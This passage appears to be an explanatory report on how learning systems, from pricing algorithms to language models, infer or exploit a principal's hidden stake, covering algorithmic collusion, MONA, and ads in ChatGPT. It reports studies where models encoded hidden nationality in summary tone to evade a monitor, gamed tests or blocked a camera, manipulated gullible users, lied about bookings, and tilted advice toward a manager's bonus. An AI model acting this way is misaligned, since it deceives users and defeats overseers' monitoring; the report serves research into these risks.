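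Real sellers may well ignore their competitors in this way. Hansen and colleagues cite an estimate that only 2.4 percent of sellers of Amazon's best-selling products used pricing programs that took competitors' prices into account. Across 830 Amazon products, they found that the top two sellers' prices tended to be higher relative to other sellers' where demand seemed steadier. That fits their explanation, but they couldn't observe the sellers' algorithms, costs or actual demand.

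### Traders that cannot see each other's orders

The trading programs that Dou and colleagues studied received an asset's current value and its value and price in the previous period, but not each other's orders or the random orders of other traders. Aggressive trading by one program moves the price against both, so a cartel would trade less aggressively. In a calm market, two programs' profits were about 75 percent of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level, or about 10 percent higher than under competition. The programs achieved this through something like a price war, in which both traded aggressively for a period or two after a large enough unexpected move in the price.

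The researchers then removed the last price from the programs' observations, and the extra profit disappeared. Hiding information worked better here than in any of the other pricing and trading experiments. It worked because the programs needed that price to respond to each other, and nothing else they saw could replace it.

In a market with many random orders, the programs colluded in a different way. They no longer responded to unusual price moves, but both still traded too cautiously and so earned more than under competition. Dou and colleagues attribute this to a bias in learning. Suppose a cautious order always earns 5, while an aggressive one earns either 26 or −14 with equal probability, for an average of 6. If the first aggressive order loses 14, the program switches to cautious orders and gets no further results to correct its low estimate. If the order earns 26, the program repeats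 it, so later results correct the overestimate, though a run of losses may still make the program switch to cautious orders. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck. Hiding the last price would probably not help here, since the programs weren't responding to it.

Collusion was weakest at intermediate levels of noise, where Goldstein describes the outcome as not collusive at all. A firm therefore can't assume more noise always makes a learning program safer. Noise made the price wars ineffective and stopped Hansen's sellers from experimenting in step, but it also created the bias that kept these traders cautious.

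### How fragile the results are

Whether pricing programs keep prices high depends largely on how they learn. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes experiments in which programs that learned only from the prices they charged could sustain prices near the monopoly level. Programs that also calculated what other prices would have earned, and updated their estimates for those prices, priced competitively. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes a proof that this second kind of updating prevents collusion between programs that had become coupled by accident. Giving programs this extra information makes sense as a remedy if they charge high prices because they lack it.

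*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that enough random exploration also eliminates collusion in some pricing games. The review found little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. The learning settings mattered less in the study of producers, where Calzolari and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations and found profit gains between 65 percent and just over 80 percent. Adding competitors gradually reduced the profit gain, to 73 percent with three firms and 67 percent with four.

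Programs may also fail to collude with partners they haven't trained with. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) cites work in which prices became competitive when programs faced new partners. When Calzolari and colleagues paired their trained programs with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 75 percent to about 40 percent. But the programs were still learning, and the gain rose back above 60 percent within a few thousand periods, so changing partners may protect customers only briefly.

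Calzolari and colleagues' programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods of training before their behaviour settled, and those of Dou and colleagues needed between 20 million and 50 billion. At one period per second, the second range is about eight months to 1,600 years. But a firm can do much of this training in simulation beforehand, and programs may start to collude well before their behaviour settles.

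Critics also question whether high prices without punishment should count as collusion. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) discusses the distinction, and *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) audits the punishments that Q-learning programs use. Customers pay high prices in either case, but the remedy depends on the cause. Hiding the last price stopped collusion among traders that relied on punishment, while sellers that misjudge their own prices need better information. A regulator that looks only for price wars would miss those sellers.

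The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. In a study described in *Learning to Charge More*, pricing software raised stations' margins only in markets with more than one station. This suggests that the software weakened competition, because software that was simply better at setting prices should also have raised margins at stations without competitors. But the researchers couldn't observe what the programs had learned, or how.

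### Selection that rewards a hidden effect

Krueger and colleagues ran experiments that hid from a learner the effect of its own past choices. In one, the learner repeatedly plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its previous self. Its reward depends on whether it cooperates or defects now and on which it chose the time before. The learner observes nothing, so it has to choose without knowing what it did last time.

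| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now but costs a full point in the next round. Krueger and colleagues trained the learner to maximise only its current reward, so it should defect, and under ordinary training it did. When they added the population-based training described earlier, large populations often learned to cooperate, even when selection took place after every round. A learner that has been cooperating starts the round in a better position, so it looks more successful at selection.

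Q-learning sometimes failed the same test without any selection. In three of five runs, the program kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. The cause resembles the one in Hansen's market. When a program usually repeats its last choice, most of its cooperation follows cooperation and earns 0, while most of its defection follows defection and earns −0.5. Its estimates then mix the effect of its current choice with the effect of the last one, which it can't see.

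As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping*, which moves learners between separate copies of the environment. If a learner cooperates and then moves on, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit, so selection no longer favours the learner that cooperated. This reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to its level under ordinary training, although learners still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time when there were only ten learners and selection happened every round.

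Context swapping did not work well in a more complicated simulation of a news recommender, where selection made the recommenders more accurate but also made users' interests drift faster and further. For a firm with 40 benchmark contracts, moving a trading program to another market each night would be too late, because the contracts pay out on the same day's average price. The firm would have to credit the payout to some other program, which amounts to removing the payout from the trading program's score.

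### What a program can learn from its own past

Hiding the contracts also works less well if the program can remember its results. A recurrent network carries information from one step to the next, and a language model may have a record of its earlier trades in its instructions. Either could use past rewards as a proxy for the contracts, as one test order revealed the sign of the stake in the worked model. The program could do this even after the firm stopped training it.

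In the trading experiments, Dou and colleagues found that longer histories of prices and values, or a record of past orders, strengthened collusion through price wars. But the profit gain of Calzolari and colleagues' producers was about the same with two remembered prices as with one, and fell to 64.5 percent with three. The researchers suspect the table had become too large to learn well. A neural network doesn't need a separate entry for each history, so this limit is unlikely to protect a firm that uses one.

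These programs stored market data rather than payoffs. The producers that met new partners come closer to inferring a hidden payoff, because they adapted when their old choices started to earn less, without being told that their partner had changed. A trading program that is still learning could adapt to a new position in the firm's contracts in the same way, although the firm might change the position again before the program finished adapting.

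### How a hidden stake differs from a hidden rival

These experiments hid what rivals did, or how a learner's earlier choices had affected its present situation, but none hid a principal's stake. The price wars have no direct counterpart when a firm hides its contracts from a program, because a rival can retaliate and 40 contracts can't. They do show that a public price can make up for much of what a program can't observe directly.

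The sellers that ignored each other are more relevant. They had no representation of something that affected their rewards, but they still profited from it because it moved with their own choices. A hidden stake can also move with a program's choices. In the worked model, a stake that is equally likely to be +40 or −40 is safe to hide because the program can't predict its sign. But suppose a derivatives desk watches the program's orders and takes a position of +40 whenever the program buys and −40 whenever it sells. The position may still average zero over the year, but the program now nets 8 from either buying 4 or selling 4, so its best order is no longer zero.

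A firm that relies on hiding therefore has to block information from the desk to the program and also keep the desk from responding to the program.

### Changing what the reward counts

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, left the learner's information alone and changed how its rewards affected training. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, including those that arrive many steps later. MONA credits it only with

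immediate reward + an overseer's approval

The approval is an estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without looking at what actually happens. The learner can still carry out a long plan if the overseer can see why each step makes sense. But it gains nothing from an early step that only makes a later reward easier to get in a way the overseer didn't foresee.

One of their tests comes close to hiding a fact that the reward depends on. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, reviewed invented loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant after reading only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time.

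Under ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, and the monitor found almost nothing. The model had learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. One applicant was a teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, the summary presented these figures as a strength. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the summary warned that she had very little disposable income. The model couldn't see her nationality when it decided on the loan, but the summary it had written earlier contained a proxy for it.

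With MONA, the model reached about the best score possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality had little effect on its decisions. MONA and ordinary training used the same rewards and the same monitor. The monitor made little difference. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, yet under ordinary training the model still hid the information in its tone.

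In a second experiment, a model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which poor code could pass. Training with MONA earned less reward but produced code that did better on the researchers' own tests. In the third experiment, a program had to push one box into a hole on a small grid. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, and under ordinary training the program learned to block the camera with one box so that it could score with both.

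In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) examined results that the MONA researchers had released for a neural network in this third test. The network cheated in 91.5 percent of games after ordinary training. After MONA training, it never cheated and completed the task as intended in 99.9 percent of games. Those figures depend on an ideal overseer. When Heath replaced it with an approval model learned from examples, the best version still never cheated, but it completed the task as intended in only 11.9 percent of games. He trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so longer training might close much of the gap.

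The approval must not depend on results. In the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval by having a fixed copy of the model finish the task and then checking the copy's decision. The trained model soon learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again.

MONA can also reduce performance, because a learner can't discover a good strategy that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues cite a famous move by DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, that experts at first thought was a mistake. MONA also offers no protection when a single action is enough to cheat. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still manage by monitoring them and correcting the reward.

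This last limit matters for the firm with 40 contracts. If the payout counts towards the reward after each order, every purchase that raises the average is rewarded immediately, and MONA leaves the incentive in place. If the payout arrives only at the end of the day, MONA stops it from reinforcing the morning's purchases, but an overseer who forecasts the firm's total profit might still approve of them because they increase the payout. The firm would have to keep the contracts out of both the reward and the overseer's forecast.

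MONA could still help with gains the firm had overlooked, such as a rise in the closing price it uses to value the program's own holdings. Under MONA, the closing valuation would no longer reward the morning's orders, and an overseer asked to judge each order as a trade would have no reason to approve of overpaying.

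## Language models that work out what they were not told

The programs that set prices in simulated markets began with no knowledge of the world, so they could discover a hidden fact only through its effect on what they saw and earned. A language model has already been trained on a large part of the internet. If the firm leaves its 40 benchmark contracts out of the model's instructions, the model may still guess from an email, the firm's name or its training data whether the firm gains when the benchmark rises or when it falls. The guess becomes a problem if the model's reward includes the contracts, or if the model is inclined to help the firm unasked.

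### Learning which users to flatter

Companies have a reason to train chatbots on users' ratings, because the ratings cost nothing and satisfied users come back. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what such training can teach. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. In most of the tests, another copy of the model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot towards the best-rated sixteenth of its conversations and away from the worst-rated sixteenth.

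In one setting the chatbot acted as a therapist for simulated users who were tempted to drink, gamble or steal. At first, every user gave high ratings to replies that encouraged them to give in, and within a few rounds the chatbot was doing so. The researchers then made most of the users prefer sound advice, leaving a gullible minority who still rewarded encouragement. Even when this minority was 2 percent of users, the chatbot learned to encourage them while advising everyone else properly.

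The chatbot never saw how a user would rate it, but it did see notes on each user's character, which described the gullible ones as easily led. The researchers worried that these notes revealed too much, so they tried other clues, with gullible users making up half the group.

| What set gullible users apart | Result |
|---|---|
| Obvious differences in their first message, with no notes | The chatbot learned to target them faster than with the notes |
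| Subtle differences in their first message, with no notes | It struggled when it had one turn, but not when it had two |
| A liking for red, when other users liked blue | It learned to target them faster than with the notes |
| Nothing at the start, because the first messages were identical | It gave harmful replies in 75% of gullible users' conversations and 20% of the others |

Liking the colour red doesn't suggest that a user is gullible, but users who liked red rated encouragement highly, and the model learned the connection during training. Williams and colleagues suspect that calling a user gullible had slowed the learning, because it made the model more careful. In all these versions, the chatbot was not told how a user would rate it, but its reward depended on that rating, and it learned to use a proxy.

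Manipulation this selective is hard to catch. If 2 percent of users are gullible, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13 percent chance of including no gullible users. Models trained with that share of gullible users scored about the same as the original model on published tests for flattery and toxic language. When the researchers had a model write out its reasoning, the reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

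The researchers tried two remedies, neither of which changed what users rewarded. Adding standard safety examples improved scores on the published tests but barely reduced the harm, even when the examples made up three quarters of the training data. Having GPT-4o-mini screen out harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. But where the chatbot had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, screening stopped the lie and the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

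Williams and colleagues also make a point in favour of hiding. In ordinary training, paid annotators rate a model's answers, and the model usually has no information about them, so it can exploit only the weaknesses that annotators share on average. Similarly, when the contracts are hidden, the trader in the worked model can exploit the firm's average position but not the daily changes in it.

These users were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how often real customers would train a chatbot in this way. In a later study, *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that 12 of 15 models used a customer's distress or money troubles to push a company's goal. But the instructions stated that goal, so the models had no stake to infer.

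### Looking up the owner's opinions

In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a new model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering contested questions. According to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025), the data scientist Jeremy Howard documented this first. When he asked about Israel and Palestine, 54 of Grok's 64 citations were about Musk's views.

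The Decoder describes one of these searches, which looked on the social network X for Musk's posts containing words such as "Israel" and "Gaza". Grok did the same for questions about abortion and immigration, but not for a question about the best type of mango. Grok's instructions did not tell it to consult Musk.

The software researcher Simon Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. When a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions. But it could identify itself as Grok 4, made by xAI, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. In response, xAI added a line to the instructions requiring Grok's answers to come from independent analysis, not from the stated beliefs of earlier Grok models, Musk or xAI. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that this ended the searches, but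 the evidence is the company's own statement.

xAI had not tried to hide Musk's views, so this wasn't a barrier that failed. It does show how few steps a model needs when its owner is famous. Grok had its own name, the name led to xAI, xAI led to Musk, and Musk's posts were public. An opinion is not an outside stake, and none of these reports found Grok slanting an answer to make Musk money. But the same steps lead just as easily to the other companies he owns.

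People could see what Grok was doing because it displayed its searches. Willison told the Associated Press that one could "watch it literally do a search on X" for what Musk had said. A model that had learned its owner's views in training would not need to search, and its log would show nothing unusual.

### Facts and preferences that survive in training data

A firm can delete a fact from a model's training data and still leave text that implies it. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues tested whether a model can work out such a fact in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). They gave five well-known cities code names, such as City 50337 for Paris, and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 examples for each. A typical example gave the approximate distance from City 50337 to Sydney. No example identified the city or mentioned a place within 2,000 kilometres of it. When the researchers asked which city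 it was, the model named it correctly 56 percent of the time, without writing out any reasoning.

Another of their tests resembles the case of a firm's daily position. They trained models on the results of individual coin flips and asked how biased the coin was. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90 percent confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 percent of the time. The models' answers were not very accurate, but they differed enough for the researchers to tell which coin a model had trained on in 22 of 24 cases with GPT-3.5 and all 8 with GPT-4.

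Suppose a firm fine-tunes a model on old trading records after deleting every mention of its contracts. If the remaining records still imply whether the contracts were long or short each day, six months of records contain enough information to distinguish a firm that was long on 70 percent of days from one that was long on 80 percent.

The models did much worse on harder puzzles, such as recognising that their examples came from a mixture of two arithmetic rules. The researchers thought models at the time were unlikely to make inferences complex enough to matter for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they compared, and both models are now several generations old.

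Training can also pass on a preference that the data never mentions. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, who told one model that it was obsessed with an animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained another model on the lists, which sometimes gave that model a preference for cats too. This happened with several OpenAI models and a small open one. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. If that is right, a firm may be able to avoid the problem by fine-tuning the whole model.

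The trading firm would face this risk if a model that knew about the 40 contracts wrote training examples for a model that didn't. Someone could check every example, find no reference to the contracts, and still miss a preference for higher prices. This scenario goes well beyond the experiment, in which the models passed on simple traits rather than a position in a market.

### Keeping a whole subject out of training

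Leaving out a whole subject works much better than leaving out a single fact. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data without text related to biological weapons. They flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list. The strictest filter removed all the flagged documents, about 8 percent of the main training set. A milder filter used a small model to keep flagged documents that were harmless in the last stage of training.

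The filtered models performed as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge. On questions about the missing subject, they did no better than chance, provided the test scored each possible answer separately so that they couldn't compare the options. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this training for all 10,000 steps, whereas a few hundred steps usually undo safeguards that developers add to a finished model.

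This fits with *Connecting the Dots*, where the training data omitted a city's name but included thousands of clues to it. O'Brien and colleagues also removed the surrounding documents, preferring to remove too much rather than too little, which left far fewer clues.

The filtered models still answered well when given a passage containing the answer. An extra safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of the subject, made it harder for them to use the passage. But no defence the researchers tested withstood further training combined with a supplied passage. Similarly, a trading model that has never read about its firm's contracts can understand an email about them.

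O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could use this limitation by keeping sensitive facts out of the model and putting them in a database that can be searched only in trusted users' sessions. A bank could do the same with its positions.

### Asking a model to ignore what it remembers

Few firms can train a model from scratch, so many will be tempted to tell a finished model to disregard what it knows. Researchers have tested such instructions because they want to check models' forecasts against past events. A model trained in 2025 may remember which shares rose in 2018, so its profits in a simulation of that year's trading, called a *backtest*, may reflect memory as well as judgement.

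In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only what people knew before January 2023. The models had probably seen the answers to some of the questions in training, while the rest were about events too recent for that. Without the instruction, the models forecast much better on the questions whose answers they had probably seen, and the instruction closed only 48 percent of that gap. It closed 91 percent on business questions but 33 percent on politics, perhaps because elections get so much press coverage.

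The later questions might have been harder, so the researchers compared the two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024, which DeepSeek-V3.2's training data covered and GPT-5.1's did not. DeepSeek's average squared error was 0.136 and GPT-5.1's was 0.204, although the two were about equally accurate on questions that neither had seen.

Models trained to reason at length followed the instruction less well than the others, even though 98.8 percent of their written reasoning did not refer to later events. Someone who read the reasoning would have thought the models were complying.

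An instruction to forget can also make a backtest less informative. In *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, Li, Wang and Ma (2026) ranked eleven small models by risk-adjusted returns in a backtest covering 2010 to 2020, then compared this with the models' ranking in 2025, after all their training data ended. The rank correlation, which is 1 if the order is identical, averaged 0.779. It fell to 0.482 with a strongly worded instruction to ignore later events, and to 0.547 when the researchers replaced company and share names with codes.

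Their own method raised the correlation to 0.846. The method runs the model once on the market data and once on a prompt meant to bring out its memories, then subtracts the memories' influence on the model's choice of words. These comparisons used a single index fund and one year of later results, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

Codes worked better in *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which disguised dates as well as names. Its models traded Chinese shares and, apart from the stock codes, saw only prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them. When one model could see the real codes, it bought a company as a "defensive blue-chip", which it could not have learned from those numbers. Given the same numbers with disguised codes, it declined to trade in all 25 cases. Ten leading models then tried to identify companies from the disguised data. The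 best results were 3.0 percent correct with one guess and 10.2 percent with five.

The difference in dates could explain why the two studies disagree about codes. A model that sees the dates and prices of an American index fund may recognise the period without the fund's name. Names also let a model use legitimate knowledge about companies, so removing them could change a ranking even if nothing had leaked.

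If the later text is withheld from training, there is no need to disguise it. *DatedGPT* (2026) compares models trained only on text up to a set date with versions also trained on later text. For one DatedGPT model, adding the later text raised the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, from 3.20 to 3.65. A competing family of models showed no gain, but it performed poorly overall.

A model with a search tool can still find what its training left out. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) therefore built a date limit into the search tool, where the model could not change it. Search engines' date filters sometimes let through pages with later information, so a second model checked each result. After both steps, 1.37 percent of the results still leaked later information.

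A firm that tells its model to disregard the 40 contracts is relying on the same kind of instruction, although remembered share prices are not an outside stake and no principal profited when the models used them.

### What makes a stake easy to guess

Public holdings are much harder to hide from a language model than private ones. A company's large shareholdings often appear in its accounts and in the news, so a model's training data may include many mentions of them. A swap between two banks may appear only in their own records.

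A company's fame probably matters too, though the evidence is thin. When Li, Wang and Ma corrected a backtest of Qwen2.5-14B for what the model remembered, its returns fell by an average of 45 percent on five of the best-known American companies, 27 percent on a mid-sized company and 1 percent on a small one. But another model, Phi-4, saw its returns fall by about 19 percent on both the famous companies and the small one.

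Old information loses its value if the stake keeps changing. In the worked model, a program gains 8 a day from a balanced stake if it sees the stake, and nothing if it can't predict the sign. Suppose the firm publishes its position once and then has a fixed chance each day of switching between +40 and −40. The table shows how often the published sign is still correct and how much the program can gain per day by relying on it.

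| Chance of switching each day | 10 trading days later | 63 trading days later, about a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% correct, worth 5.34 | 64% correct, worth 0.63 |
| 10% | 55% correct, worth 0.09 | 50% correct, worth nothing |

A model that relies on its training data may have information that is more than a year old. That information is useless for contracts that change every week, but for a shareholding that the firm has kept for ten years, it is as good as the current accounts. A search tool also gives the model fresh information whenever the firm publishes its position again.

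To look up a stake, the model has to know whose it is. A firm could remove its name, email addresses and staff names from everything its trading agent reads, as researchers did with the names of shares. This is more practical for an agent that only places orders than for one that writes to clients, who need to know which firm they are dealing with.

The firm could test its disguise the way Zhu and colleagues did, by giving several strong models everything the agent will see and asking them who the owner is and which way its contracts point. If the models do better than chance over many days, the input contains a proxy.

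This test can still miss a proxy that only training would reveal. No outside model could have inferred that users who liked red were gullible, because nothing connected the two except the ratings. If the trading agent's reward includes the contracts, the agent could learn a similar connection during training from data that looks harmless to every model tested.

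## Chatbots that carry advertising

A chatbot that recommends hotels affects which hotels people book. If its owner also sells advertising to hotels, the owner has an outside stake in the recommendation. OpenAI took on such a stake on 9 February 2026, when it began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States. By default, OpenAI keeps ChatGPT from seeing those ads, which hides part of the company's earnings from an AI agent that more than a billion people now use.

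### How OpenAI separates ads from answers

OpenAI set out its rules for ads in January, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). It promised to label ads, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers, and not let them influence those answers. It also promised not to optimise for the time people spend in ChatGPT. Adults see the ads on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month in the United States. OpenAI does not place ads near conversations about health or politics.

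The promise ruled out something OpenAI had reportedly considered. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI discusses an ad-driven strategy centered on ChatGPT scale and media partnerships* relays a report that early discussions included ads within answers as well as alongside them. PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* (2026) mentions December 2025 reports that OpenAI's models could give priority to sponsored content.

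EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how OpenAI picks an ad. Software turns the conversation into search queries and *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent its content, and uses them to find ads that might match. A language model trained for this job reads the conversation and nominates candidates. Other programs check that each ad is eligible and relevant, that it follows OpenAI's policies, and that the advertiser still has budget. An auction then decides which ad appears and at what price, and a different model writes a neutral introduction to it. The ad system shares no models or code with the system that writes the answer.

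ChatGPT normally can't see the ad under its own answer, according to OpenAI's help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*. A user can share the ad with the model by choosing "Ask ChatGPT". If the user also lets ChatGPT refer to past chats, it can use information about the advertiser from that conversation in later ones. Clicking on an ad or hiding it adds nothing to ChatGPT's memory.

OpenAI uses this barrier to keep ads from influencing ChatGPT's answers, but the answers can still influence which ads appear. The ad system reads the current conversation, and for users with personalisation switched on it can also use ChatGPT's own replies, past chats and memories.

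OpenAI's financial stake in advertising has grown quickly. In *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), OpenAI reported that by 31 August its ad revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion, from tens of thousands of advertisers. In most campaigns, advertisers now pay per click or use bidding tuned to an outcome such as a sale. Code on their websites can report purchases to OpenAI, which can then measure what its ads led people to do.

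In September OpenAI also began testing *Sponsored Agents*, chatbots that businesses pay for and users can talk to after clicking an ad (*Reimagining advertising with AI*). OpenAI labels these conversations as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier chat, according to the Korean article *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로* (최, 2026). A Sponsored Agent doesn't need its own barrier because it works openly for the advertiser, like a salesperson in a shop.

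*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) explains that Google includes ads by default for all users in AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, and draws them from campaigns that advertisers already run in its search and shopping services. OpenAI, by contrast, keeps its more expensive plans free of ads. In January, Google said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, according to Goldman (2026) in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*.

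A company can also profit from a conversation that contains no ads. Meta may use what people discuss with its AI to choose the ads they see elsewhere on its platforms. A user who sees no ads in the chat could wrongly conclude that Meta has nothing to gain from the conversation.

### What models do when they can see the money

Several research groups have tested the opposite arrangement, in which the model knows about a commercial interest. Their experiments indicate what OpenAI might prevent by hiding the ads from the model.

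Wu and colleagues tested how models handle conflicts between the interests of users and advertisers. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeats their four experiments with twelve models. The models again favoured sponsored products, but a user request of about thirty tokens for a comparison table removed the effect in every model. A table may help because it shows the prices side by side, so the user can see that the sponsored product costs more. The table did not protect users when the sponsored product was itself harmful.

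The user also has to think to ask. The exact rates in such experiments deserve some caution, because the replication found three errors that a programmer could make without noticing while following the original description. Even so, the replication's main estimate for GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, was within four percentage points of the original.

A model doesn't always favour a product that carries a commercial label. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a finding by Allouah and colleagues that shopping agents react differently to a "sponsored" label than to an endorsement from the shopping platform. A company that wants to hide a stake must therefore do more than delete the word "sponsored", because an endorsement that the platform sells would reflect the same stake.

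The same paper describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues on how this affects people. The 2,012 participants chose an eBook, either through ordinary search or by talking to a chatbot. The researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so on average these were no better than the rest. People chose the sponsored books substantially more often when the chatbot actively promoted them than when a search page displayed them prominently.

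Salvi and colleagues then compared how many participants in each group would rather keep their book than take a dollar, and found no significant difference. The persuaded readers may have liked their books just as much. But a dollar and a poor choice of eBook are both small losses, so the result is weak evidence about a chatbot that steers someone towards the wrong mortgage.

*Selective Elicitation* uses simulated shopping to study a less visible method, in which the agent favours a sponsor through the questions it asks. Suppose a sponsored laptop has an excellent screen and a poor battery. An agent that asks how much the user cares about screens, but never mentions batteries, can then honestly recommend that laptop based on the user's answers. Someone who checked only the recommendation would find nothing wrong with it.

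The interest can also be one manager's pay, as in *Loyalty Capture* (2026). In one trial, the chief executive would get a bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million, and the forecast was $9.77 million. Ending a research programme would save $75,000 and lift income to $9.845 million. The model worked this out in its reasoning and noted that it should consider the long term. It then argued that the $525,000 already spent on the programme could not be recovered and that proven products would bring a better near-term return.

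Models in this experiment could mention the bonus openly and treat it as a business reason, without identifying it as a conflict of interest. A monitor that looks for signs of guilt in a model's reasoning would miss this, because the model is not concealing a conflict it has noticed. The bonus has no bearing on whether the research is worthwhile, so hiding it from the models would have had no downside.

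Disclosing ads to users is a weak substitute for hiding them from the model. *Ads for Agents* (2026) cites evidence that users often fail to recognise ads in chatbot answers even when the answer carries a notice. The paper itself studies ads in the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools. A tool can return an ad with the data the model requested, and the model then reads both the ad and its label. Commercial content in a model's input changes which products and tools it selects. A company that keeps its own ads out of the input would therefore also have to check what tools return.

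All these tests introduced the commercial interest through the input of an already trained model, and none used further training to reward the model for serving it. Removing this information from the input should remove most of the effect, so the tests support OpenAI's decision to keep ads away from the model that writes the answers. They don't show what a model would learn if its training depended on ad revenue.

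### What revenue could teach a model that never sees an ad

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT about a squeaking office chair. One possible answer explains how to tighten the bolts. Another suggests that the chair is worn out and compares new ones. Few advertisers are interested in bolts and many sell chairs, so the ads might earn an average of 0.1 cents after the first answer and 3 cents after the second, to use invented figures. If a company trained its chatbot on ad revenue, the second kind of answer would become more common, even if the chatbot had no information about any advertiser. Because the ad system reads the answer before choosing the ad, the company's gain depends on the answer, just as the trading firm's gain depended on the program's orders when the derivatives desk copied them.

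Hiding is much more effective at preventing favouritism towards a particular advertiser. If two furniture shops each win half the auctions at random, a chatbot that can't see the auction gains nothing by naming one over the other. OpenAI has many advertisers and their bids change, so its stake in any one brand may often be unpredictable. In November it added deals with Magnite and PubMatic, whose software advertisers use to bid for space across many websites, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*. The stake would be predictable if one shop outbid everyone all year, as it is for a firm that is always long.

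OpenAI's interest in purchases in general hardly varies. Whichever advertiser wins the auction, the company earns more when people talk about things they can buy, and it has more chances to show ads when they talk for longer. In the worked model, hiding a stake that never changed direction did not change what the program learned. A chatbot trained on revenue could therefore treat brands fairly and still recommend too many purchases.

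Product choices could have the same effect even if revenue plays no part in training. A company might test two versions of its chatbot that users rate equally highly, and find that one brings in $5 of advertising revenue per thousand conversations and the other $6. If the company keeps the second version, and makes a similar choice every month, it selects for whatever habits produce the extra revenue, even if the people running the tests don't know what those habits are.

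A chatbot may also favour its owner because of information in its training data or online. News about ChatGPT's ads is public and can end up in the training data of later models. OpenAI has announced that HubSpot, which sells customer-management software, and the online-shop platform Shopify are its first advertising partners in their fields. A model that searches for its maker's interests, as Grok did with Elon Musk's opinions, could find this in seconds. A researcher could test whether it would then recommend Shopify more often.

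### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI has publicly committed to more than hiding its advertising interests from the model. It has promised to optimise answers for what is most helpful to the user, which would keep ad revenue out of the model's reward. Asad Awan of OpenAI told reporters that ads "do not influence the core organic model", according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). Taken literally, his statement covers both the model's training and its input.

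In these statements OpenAI does not describe how it measures helpfulness in training, or how it chooses between versions of ChatGPT. If it counts a purchase or a long conversation as a sign that an answer was helpful, the reward would indirectly include the stake. OpenAI has also said that it prioritises users' trust and experience over revenue, but it could still use revenue to choose between two versions that users trust equally.

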